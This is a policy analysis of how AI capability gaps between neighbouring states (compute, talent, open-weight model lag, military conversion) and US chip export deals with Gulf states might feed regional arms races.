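# AI capability gaps between neighbouring states and the risk of regional arms races

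## Why AI differences between neighbours matter

A very small number of states can design artificial intelligence (AI) chips, train the strongest models and run them at scale. Most buy or borrow some part of this from abroad, and many can do little of it. An AI capability gap is a lasting difference between two states in what they can do with AI. Most writing on the subject deals with the gap between the United States and China, or between those two and everyone else. The gaps between neighbours, such as India and Pakistan or Israel and Iran, get less attention, although most states have their worst quarrels with nearby states. Such a gap might push regional rivals into an arms race, and decisions by the US and Chinese governments and a few companies might do much to create it.

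### Compute and models

Compute is the industry's word for the specialised chips used for AI, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs both. Developers use compute to train a model, feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting its parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output). Running the trained model also uses compute for each request. Training a leading model takes an enormous concentration of chips, but a much smaller cluster can run a finished one, a difference that matters a good deal for poorer states.

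Few countries can make advanced AI chips, because the supply chain relies on a single firm at several points, which Ereli (2026) describes in *The Compute Hierarchy*. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures more than 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. It needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The American company Nvidia designs most AI processors. A state that wanted its own supply would have to reproduce all of these capabilities. China is trying to do so because US export controls bar it from the best foreign chips, but it still trails in making the most advanced ones.

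Finished AI chips are also concentrated in a few places. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world AI computing capacity at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, and counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15%. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, by a separate Epoch AI count. A government seeking compute may therefore have to negotiate with a company as much as with another government.

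*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) defines a frontier model as one of the most advanced and capable models at a given time. The frontier moves, so a state that matches today's best models and then stops will soon be behind. Keeping up costs more than nearly any government can afford. India, a large country with serious ambitions, has budgeted $1.25 billion for its national compute programme, according to Ereli. The big American cloud companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025 alone, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a study for Chatham House. Public budgets and company spending are not directly comparable, but at 240 to one, the gap would remain large even after substantial adjustments.

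Other states still have some access to advanced AI because some developers publish their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, and once a government has a copy on its own machines, other governments cannot take it away. Most of the popular open-weight models are Chinese. Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that the five most heavily used models in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of systems, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies. Späth argues in *The Great AI Game* (2026) that open models have repeatedly closed the gap to the frontier within months, so states outside the top two can get AI good enough for most strategic purposes without building a frontier model.

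It is unclear how long this will last. Weaker models are catching up partly through distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's outputs, and the leading companies are working to prevent it. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the gap between the best systems and the open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". Losing access to American models is an inconvenience for a state if the premium is small, but could be a military problem if it is large and growing.

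In June 2026 governments saw how quickly they could lose access to advanced AI. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two strongest models, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and access to them. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it would extend access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according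 to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

A ban on all foreigners doesn't create a gap between two foreign neighbours, because both lose the same thing, but a selective ban would. The US government also authorised release to selected trusted partners that month.

### Why the neighbour comes first

A regional power is a state with large influence over its neighbours but without the global reach of the United States or China. Scholars agree on little else about the definition. Nolte (2010), in *How to compare regional powers*, quotes a demanding version under which such a state must be able to stand up to any coalition of the others in its region. Pakistan would fail that test, and so, probably, would every state in the Middle East. The political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver used a looser standard and counted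 eleven regional powers: Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Their 2003 list leaves out the United Arab Emirates, now one of the more determined buyers of AI. The looser standard still suits this subject better, because a region with one unchallenged power is not at risk of an arms race. Nolte finds few such regions, since most have competing centres of power.

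Buzan and Wæver's *Regions and Powers* describes regional security complexes, which are groups of states whose main security worries are so closely linked that nobody can sensibly analyse one state's safety apart from the others'. In their account, these complexes form region by region because most threats travel more easily over short distances than long ones. Armies have to march, and refugees and insurgents mostly cross the nearest border. Only the strongest powers can project force across the world, so all other states watch their neighbours first.

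Whether a strong neighbour becomes a threat depends on the history between the two states as well as the distance between them. Buzan describes this history as a pattern of "amity and enmity", running from friendship through indifference to suspicion and fear. Stivachtis (2021), in *A Mediterranean Region?*, explains that this pattern differs from the balance of power because enmity is slow to change. Greece worries more about Turkey than about its other neighbours, and that worry does not change each time the military balance shifts. Enmity has also persisted in South Asia, where Buzan (2011), in *The South Asian security complex in a decentring world order*, found that much had happened since his earlier study but little had changed structurally, apart from growing ties with East Asia as China rose.

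Outside powers enter these clusters, often at the invitation of local states. Nolte notes that smaller states in many regions cultivate special relations with the superpower to limit the influence of the would-be regional leader. Arms sales have long been one form of such a relationship, and the supply of AI chips and models could easily become another.

Buzan and Wæver's (2003) assumption about distance holds only in part for AI. Software crosses the world in a fraction of a second, and a cyberattack does not get weaker with distance. They raised a version of this problem in *Reflections on conceptualising international security*, a late chapter of the same book, where they asked whether their assumption would still hold as technology made distant places easier to reach. But many of the most important military uses of AI, such as guiding drones, picking out targets in surveillance footage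 and keeping troops supplied, still depend on something physical reaching the enemy. Governments also tend to have local reasons for using hackers, even though hackers can strike from anywhere. Distance matters least for criminals and the great powers, which can reach everybody.

Suppose a state relies on open-weight models that trail the best American ones by a few months. It has no quarrel with the United States, and the lag puts it at some commercial disadvantage and perhaps hurts its pride. Now suppose a rival across a disputed border signs a deal for a large supply of American chips and the strongest American models, and uses them to sort drone footage and search for flaws in the first state's networks. The first state is no further behind the United States than before, but its generals now have a much bigger problem than that lag. They would hardly have noticed if the deal had gone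 to a friendly neighbour, just as a large Norwegian lead in AI would not alarm Sweden.

In *Import Imperatives*, the policy writer Anton Leicht similarly separates the reasons to want the best AI regardless of what others have from the reasons not to fall behind them. Among the latter, he argues that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts a "security deficit", though he concedes that nobody yet knows whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Some figures from recent wars give a sense of what a lead might mean. Späth reports that Israel's army, which had produced about 50 bombing targets a year in Gaza, could produce around 100 a day with AI systems. Späth also reports that in tests of the American targeting system Maven, a cell of 20 people matched the speed of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. A rival general would still find these figures worrying, even though they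 measure only how fast a staff produces targets and not whether the targets were right or whether hitting them won anything.

Writing in The Straits Times in 2026, Zenobia Chan argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that whether AI is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible matters more to her region than who builds the smartest model. That ranking is sensible for states whose main worry is being cut off, but it fits less well where two neighbours have fought before and expect to fight again.

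### The claim in four links

The fear that AI gaps will destabilise regions usually arrives as a single thought, but it contains four separate claims:

1. Unequal access to chips and models leads to exclusive deals, in which a supplier state or company equips one country and shuts out its rivals or rival suppliers.
2. Those deals make the countries that sign them dependent on outsiders.
3. Dependence, together with fear of the neighbour, leads rivals to arm competitively.
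4. Competitive arming raises the risk of war.

Any of the four links in this chain can fail, so the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each link had a 70% chance of holding, given that the previous one had held, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones. But a region can reach the end of the chain without passing through every step. For example, a government may arm against a neighbour's home-grown lead in AI even without an exclusive deal. So if an early link failed, the suppliers would not be to blame, though the region would not necessarily be safe.

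Exclusive deals are plausible because scarcity lets a seller choose its customers. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives three reasons why American developers and officials might favour trusted buyers: the risk of distillation, the risk of misuse, and a possible shortage of computing power. A fourth reason is political. Ereli describes how the American deals with Gulf governments in May 2025 bundled chips with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment, much as mid-twentieth-century arms deals did. However, a supplier can also sell to both sides, which is often more profitable, and a state that is shut out can turn to open models. In April 2026, as Anthropic was restricting Mythos, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models with open weights, which ORF Middle East calls a Chinese counter-offer.

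Most access deals create some dependence. Ereli warns that a state that aligns with one supplier gets chips now but accepts that its future supply will depend on that supplier's foreign policy. Späth agrees that no state outside the United States and China can control every layer of the technology, but he thinks governments can still choose, spread and bargain over their dependence. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) similarly concludes from the cases of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for most countries, but that reliance on Washington or Beijing is not inevitable. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise middle powers to make others depend on them too, by finding a point in the supply chain that others cannot do without, as Taiwan did by investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

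The evidence that dependence and fear produce competitive arming is more indirect. Bego finds that governments increasingly treat reliance on foreign AI as a vulnerability and invest in their own AI and defence industries. But she mostly documents fear of suppliers rather than neighbours. Fear of suppliers could still lead to fear between neighbours because, as Stivachtis describes, states notice the threats others pose to them far more readily than the threats they pose to others. A government that buys AI to protect itself may therefore not see why its neighbour is alarmed. This is the beginning of a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe. But an alarmed neighbour does not have to arm. It can look for its own patron, spend its money on using AI in industry and public services, or decide that the gap is no threat. Buzan and Wæver emphasise this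 last possibility because, in their theory, the distribution of power does not determine what leaders treat as a danger.

Arms can deter war as well as lead to it, yet the last link, from arming to war, is the one people most often take for granted. Bego warns that a more militarised AI market with more competitors would bring greater instability, though she calls her projections speculative and does not study AI's battlefield value. Scholars have also long disagreed about how the balance of power affects the risk of war. Power transition theorists, whose work Nolte summarises, hold that relations are most stable when one state is far ahead, and that the danger grows when a dissatisfied challenger draws level. They had the great powers in mind, but the political scientist Douglas Lemke has extended the argument to regions. If they are right, a wide AI gap between neighbours may be fairly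 safe while it lasts, and the risk rises as the weaker state catches up.

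## What an AI capability gap consists of

The AI capability gap between two states has four components: compute, talent, access to models, and conversion, which means turning the other three into something a ministry or an army can use. A state can have more chips than its neighbour but fewer people who can use them, or a first-rate model that its army does not use. Whether a weaker state is catching up therefore depends on which components one counts. Analysts have some measure for each, but any of these measures can be badly wrong.

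### Compute

Analysts usually measure a country's computing power by converting its chips into H100-equivalents and adding them up, so that an old chip counts for less than a new one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects many of the public estimates, some from customs records.

These records do not always agree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz explains the mismatch by smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled to China through 2025. The error could easily be larger for a regional power that few analysts follow, since China is one of the most closely watched buyers in the world.

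The unit usually compares chips by how many calculations they perform per second, but running a finished model also depends on how quickly a chip can fetch the model's parameters from memory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that newer chips can outperform older ones at running models by much more than the difference in calculations per second suggests. A state with the latest chips may therefore have a bigger practical lead than its total in this unit implies.

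Some published rankings are wrong. Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, puts the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. That would make each chip as powerful as about 120 H100s. The UAE figure also exceeds the world total, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at just over 15 million. The ranking may include unbuilt data centres.

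Announced capacity is easy to confuse with working capacity, especially in the Gulf. In December 2026 Khazna, a data-centre company belonging to the Emirati state-owned group G42, finished two buildings that will supply the first 200 megawatts (MW) of the UAE–US AI Campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is only now entering commissioning, so this capacity is not yet working. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) mentions that Khazna was about to deliver another 100 MW in the emirate of Ajman. If each chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 200 MW would run around 100,000 of the newest Nvidia chips.

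Saudi Arabia's stated plans are much bigger. Its state-backed company Humain wants up to 6,000 MW by 2034, according to The Media Line, a news agency covering the Middle East. The agency also reports that one planned 500 MW centre could house up to 600,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That leaves about 830 watts per chip, but Nvidia rates the chip at up to 1,400 watts, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong.

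The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its partners plan to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030. The rest of the 500,000 fits the figure in iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a technology vendor's blog post, which says Qatar can import up to 300,000 through 2028. Both totals are larger than 200 MW could run, but the Emirati buildings are already standing and most of the other chips are years away. By the time those chips arrive, they will make up a smaller share of the world's AI compute than they would today. Bogaart and her colleagues report that the world's quarterly additions of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held until 2030, which is far from certain, the world would be adding nearly 40 times as much compute each year as it does now.

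Joshi describes a February 2026 agreement to build a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian rules that require the data to stay in the country. Its planned speed is 8 exaflops, or eight quintillion operations a second. An H100 chip performs about a quadrillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so the machine would equal roughly 8,000 H100s, or fewer if the sponsors quoted the speed at a lower precision. It would still rank among India's most powerful AI systems.

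A state does not necessarily control the chips on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) lists the AI-related activities that take place in each country and, separately, those that companies headquartered there carry out anywhere in the world. Swiss companies carry out nine such activities, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Four take place in Vietnam, but Vietnamese companies carry out only one. Liu and Turobov stress that neither list establishes government control. By iFynx's figures, 200,000 of Qatar's 300,000 chips would go to American-run data centres and only 100,000 to the Qatari company Qai.

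AI chips can also be far from their users. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that AI chips, unlike missiles, do not have to be kept nearby, because people can use them remotely. A state with no data centres may be renting a great deal of compute abroad, while another hosts huge data centres that serve customers in California. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it as separate questions.

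Military planners need to know how much compute a government could still use in a crisis if its supplier objected. A host government could send soldiers into a foreign-run data centre, but the operator could lock the software and the manufacturer could stop supplying parts. Compute rented abroad would be even easier to lose. Chips at home, however, are within an enemy's reach. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the Emirates were replacing their single campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target.

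Public information is worst on some of the states most relevant to regional arms races. Liu and Turobov profile 47 countries and territories, including India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the UAE, but not Pakistan or Iran.

### Talent

Israel and Turkey are useful to compare because both have large technical workforces of their own. The Media Line reported in late 2025 that Israel had more than 360,000 technology workers, over 10% of its labour market, and that Turkey had more than 213,000 workers in information and communications technology. Turkey has more than eight times Israel's population, so the gap is much wider per person. But Turkey produces nearly 100,000 graduates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so the current numbers may understate its prospects.

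Most people counted as technology workers have never trained or adapted a large model. A few hundred who have, and whom an army trusts with its secrets, may matter more than 100,000 who build websites. Governments seldom publish how many such people they have, and some probably don't know.

The Gulf states have a different problem. Nearly 90% of the UAE's labour force of about 9.4 million are expatriates, and Saudi Arabia reports a 50% hiring gap in advanced AI roles. Foreign engineers can be as good as local ones, and the UAE has shown that a rich state can attract them quickly. But as with hosted chips, the government benefits from them without being sure of keeping them, since many could go home in a war.

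Citizens leave as well. More than 100,000 Israelis left the country, temporarily or for good, in the first year of the war that began in October 2023, and many came from the technology sector. In surveys, 15% to 20% of Israeli technology workers said they were considering relocation, though this is much weaker evidence than actual departures. Over 150,000 skilled workers emigrated from Turkey in 2023–24. Emigration can also move skills from one neighbour to another. The Israeli outsourcing company AllSTARSIT planned to move 250 developers to Dubai within a year, which required no export-control approval.

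### Models and the open-weight lag

A ministry may be allowed to use the best closed models today, but it can lose that permission suddenly, as happened in June 2026. It would then have to fall back on open-weight models, so the capability gap depends a good deal on how far these trail the closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. It takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests of ability, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

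The lag depends on the date and on the model's country of origin. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, so a government that could not use Chinese models, perhaps because its supplier forbade them, would trail by about six months instead of three. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar averages from a different index, about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026.

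In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag slightly lower in July, at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December AISI reported that the gap had broadly held. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the open model matched a closed one from June on three simulated networks that the institute uses to test attackers.

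The true lag may be longer than these figures. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Raschka adds that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. An ally with early access to such a model would have a bigger lead over its neighbour than the public scores show.

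A lagging model can still do a lot of damage. Bogaart and her colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published security fixes for the Firefox browser before those fixes had reached users. Without human help, the model worked out what each fix repaired and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have stolen files from a user who opened a malicious web page. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. A government whose officials use Firefox could therefore be vulnerable to an attacker whose model is half a year out of date.

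### Speed, premium and four possible worlds

Winter-Levy et al. at Carnegie combine the frontier premium with the speed at which the best models improve. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios for states outside the top two.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

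In the Chokepoint World scenario, one or a few companies build AI systems that others cannot easily copy. The labs learn to block distillation, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap between American and Chinese models widens quickly. National security agencies then push to restrict the best models, which by this stage have far stronger cyber and military abilities than today's, and the world divides into those with access to them and those without.

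The premium, meaning how much better the best models are than those available to everyone, largely determines who creates the gap between two rival neighbours. If the premium is large, the supplier creates the gap by permitting only one neighbour to use the best models, since the other cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. If it is small, both can have nearly the same model, and whichever puts it to use sooner takes the lead. The speed of AI progress affects how much time the slower neighbour has to correct a mistake. When progress is slow, a general staff can spend three years on a bad procurement programme and recover. When it is fast, the same three years might leave it several generations behind.

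The present looks most like Transform or Die. The general lag is around three months, and progress is fast. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index that was above the already steep trend. Cybersecurity, where the lag is about twice as long, is closer to Chokepoint World. Winter-Levy and his co-authors concede that the two variables are not fully independent, since progress that depends on huge amounts of compute could be fast and also bring a large premium.

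Measuring a capability gap in months can hide its size, because three months of fast progress may bring more improvement than a year of slow progress. Epoch AI calculated that the four-month average lag in early 2026 amounted to 8 points on its index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress sped up while the lag stayed at four months, the weaker neighbour would fall further behind in ability, but the gap measured in months would not change.

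### Conversion

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting the best AI for their governments and economies. Rival neighbours also compete to adapt it for their armies, and the contest involves at least four things: relevant data, links between the model and the equipment that acts on its output, people trained to use it, and enough electricity.

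Surveys of AI use are the easiest measure to find but perhaps the least useful for judging a capability gap, because a country where few people use AI can still have an arms industry that is good at building it into weapons. Nearly 60% of people in the UAE use generative AI, the highest share in the world, according to a Microsoft index cited by The Media Line. The share in Turkey is 19.2%, and only 7.5% of Turkish businesses report having integrated AI. Yet the Turkish drone maker Baykar claims to hold 65% of the global market for unmanned aircraft. In 2025 its TB3 naval drone completed more than 100 fully autonomous flights from a Turkish warship, using AI developed in Turkey.

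Baykar's market share is the company's own claim, and autonomous flights in peacetime are weak evidence of how well a drone would work under jamming. Its new unmanned fighter, the Kızılelma, flies on a Ukrainian-designed engine, so Turkey still depends on a foreign supplier for hardware, despite its lead in software.

Military data is harder to measure than the other parts of a capability gap. To recognise a neighbour's camouflaged vehicles, a model needs many pictures of them in the same terrain and season. An army that has watched the same border for decades may have a better collection of these than a richer rival, but the pictures may be stored on unlabelled tapes, which would make them hard to use for training. Outsiders cannot tell whether the collection is ready to use, and the neighbouring state often can't either.

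Electricity is one part of the gap that can be measured. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the planned Emirati campus, at full capacity, could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand. A site's planned power supply limits how many chips it can run, but it doesn't show whether the grid will deliver that power, or who will face shortages on hot summer days if it can't.

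### The same model with ten times the compute

Suppose two neighbours, North and South, both run the open model Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Stored at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need 18 chips, and a copy with some working memory needs about 24. South has 240 chips and can run 10 copies at once, while North has 2,400 and can run 100.

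Suppose each copy can support 20 agents at once, where an agent is a model that works through a multi-step task on its own. Suppose also that one agent can examine drone footage as fast as the drone records it. Both numbers are invented, but changing them would not affect the ratio between the neighbours.

| Task | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working at once | 200 | 2,000 |
| Live drone feeds examined | 200 | 2,000 |
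| Time to examine 10,000 hours of stored footage | 50 hours | 5 hours |
| Chance of at least one success when each agent tries once, at 0.1% per try | 18% | 86% |
| Hardest problem the model can solve at all | Same | Same |

The footage is the clearest example of why compute could matter in a war. If a mobile missile launcher appears somewhere in those 10,000 hours, North finds it the same morning, while South learns only where it was two days earlier. But if each side has only 150 drones in the air, South can already examine every feed, and North's spare capacity is useless until it buys more drones.

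Extra compute also lets a state make more attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1%, going from 200 attempts to 2,000 raises that chance from about 18% to about 86%. When *p* is 10%, either number of attempts is almost certain to produce a success, and when *p* is zero, neither can. Extra compute therefore helps most with problems at the edge of the model's ability, provided that someone can easily check the answers. An attack on a computer network is easy to check because it either works or it doesn't. A forecast of what the neighbour's prime minister will do next week can't be checked in advance, so 2,000 guesses are not much better than 200.

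Ten times the compute also doesn't make a single chain of reasoning ten times faster, because each step has to wait for the one before, though it might help somewhat. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot sells a version of that model that runs two to three times as fast at twice the price. North's commander might get an answer in one minute instead of three, but it would be the same answer, including any errors.

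### Do open models equalise neighbours?

The example supports part of the popular claim that open models put neighbours on an equal footing. North and South can solve problems up to the same difficulty, and no supplier can change that by withdrawing a licence. Running a capable model also keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before, so a state that cannot obtain 24 data-centre chips for the largest model can use a smaller one or wait for small models to improve.

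But downloading a model is much easier than putting it to use across an army. Running it for a whole army takes many more chips than running one copy. Adapting it takes even more, because fully training a model of this size requires several times as much memory as running it. Adapting it also takes skilled engineers who understand what the army wants, and even wealthy Saudi Arabia reports trouble filling half of its advanced AI jobs. Connecting the adapted model to radars, radios and maps that a dozen contractors built over thirty years takes longer still, and a better model speeds up only some of that work.

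How far open models narrow the gap between two neighbours therefore depends on which tasks matter between them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says the distinction between uses that need the best AI and uses that need only "good enough" AI is critical and often unresolved. Translating intercepted messages probably needs only good-enough AI, so open models bring rivals close together on that task. Watching a long border with thousands of cameras may not need the best model either, but it needs many chips, so the richer neighbour keeps its lead.

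Open models trail the best closed ones by more in offensive hacking than they do overall, which favours a neighbour with access to the closed models. But an attacker may need only one way in, and South could afford thousands of attempts at $1,000 each. North has more networks to protect, so it could have ten times South's compute and still be more exposed.

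## Exclusive deals for chips and models

A government can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, but it needs chips to run it. To get large numbers of advanced chips, it nearly always has to buy from an American company, and the sale often requires an American export licence. The conditions of these purchases attract less attention than the headline numbers, but they largely determine whether a deal creates a capability gap between two neighbours. A deal can exclude the seller's competitors while leaving the seller free to supply the buyer's rivals, or it can do the reverse.

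### How an access deal works

The November 2026 agreement between the United States and Qatar has most of the usual parts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out the terms. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

Such a deal depends on export controls. American exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, to ship advanced AI chips to Qatar. Without that requirement, Qatar could order directly from Nvidia, and Washington would have little to bargain with. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, an analysis of the first Gulf agreements in 2025, attributes US leverage there to the existing ban. It suggests that officials might introduce licence requirements elsewhere to gain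 the same leverage.

The governments then agree on a volume. Qatar's 300,000 chips through 2028 are a ceiling, and the country could end up with far fewer.

The licences come with security conditions. Data-centre operators must control physical and remote access to their facilities and check who their customers are, and BIS monitors whether they comply. The conditions are mainly meant to keep Chinese companies from using the chips, but the same checks could keep out anyone else the supplier distrusts, including a neighbouring state's army.

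Some deals also restrict the buyer's business with other suppliers. When the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024, it insisted that the Emirati company G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. Commerce's announcement mentions no such promise by Qatar.

In return, the buyer usually agrees to invest in the United States. The chip deal with Qatar follows a May 2025 economic partnership that the Commerce Department values at $1.2 trillion or more. That is over five times Qatar's annual GDP, so a large part of the money may never arrive.

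Finally, the supplier can change its mind. Just Security points out that the United States could limit or withdraw export licences if it thought a Gulf state had broken the terms. The Gulf states could in turn freeze their payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. The supplier's position is strongest before delivery, because withdrawing a licence doesn't remove chips already delivered. But AI chips age quickly, so a buyer that wants to stay near the frontier will soon need another licence.

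### Three strategies for a supplier

In a July 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, Leicht offers an explanation of why a superpower would make exclusive deals instead of selling to everyone or to nobody. He describes three views of what it would mean for the United States or China to win the AI race, each implying a different way of treating customers.

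A government that expects a military victory treats AI as a weapon, so it guards its best chips and models and worries that they will leak through third countries because of smuggling, spies or badly protected data centres. Strict controls mostly get in the way of a government that wants a commercial victory, because it treats AI more like oil and sells as widely as it can to gain influence through market share.

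The remaining strategy is to build a sphere of influence. The supplier offers access to AI as a reward, on conditions that tie the buyer to the supplier and keep the supplier's adversary out of the market. Leicht includes exclusive access deals in this strategy, where the buyer offers natural resources, manufacturing capacity or something else the supplier needs. He sees the Biden administration's chip policy as a clear example.

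The military strategy can shut out a neighbour just as firmly, though. Leicht expects that under tight controls, middle powers would have to pick a patron and prove they could keep its secrets. The supplier might refuse one of two rivals only because it feared leaks, but the refused government would still see its enemy getting chips it could not buy.

Leicht thinks the choice of strategy depends on how useful AI is in war compared with business, how far the best models are ahead of publicly available ones, and how scarce chips remain. When he wrote, the best open models were about half a year behind. The overall lag has since fallen to about three months, which weakens closed models as a bargaining tool. However, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC warned in mid-2026 that the chip shortage had no immediate solution, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).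 A supplier can therefore probably get more in exchange for chips than for access to most models. The likeliest exception is models with advanced hacking ability.

China has had less to offer. Just Security cited public estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make about 400,000 of Huawei's AI chips in 2025, too few even for China's own market. The first announced deployment of those chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000. China's open-weight models are a much stronger offer, but any country can download them, so China can't use them to favour Pakistan over India, for example.

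### US export policy since January 2025

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to settle most of these questions with a single rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers, with unlimited access to American AI chips for the top tier, limited access for the middle and none for the bottom, as KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* describes. The rule also required a licence to export the most advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions for favoured buyers, and brought the weights of some AI models under export control.

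The middle tier held most of the world, including the Gulf monarchies, India, Pakistan and some American allies, such as Poland and Estonia. Governments in this tier resented the rule, but it did little to separate neighbours such as India and Pakistan, because they faced the same kind of limit.

Exporters never had to comply with most of the rule. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, that it would replace the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. However, the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that BIS relied on a remaining part of it in July 2026 to keep requiring licences for some buyers in the UAE.

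The present policy dates from 19 November 2026, when BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the replacement. The United States again relies mainly on its older lists of countries to decide which exports of advanced chips need a licence. It requires one for exports to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and to countries on two other lists, one of which covers countries that raise missile technology concerns. It has also extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips sent there would end up in China. American companies in those five countries can still get chips without a licence if the exporters report the shipments.

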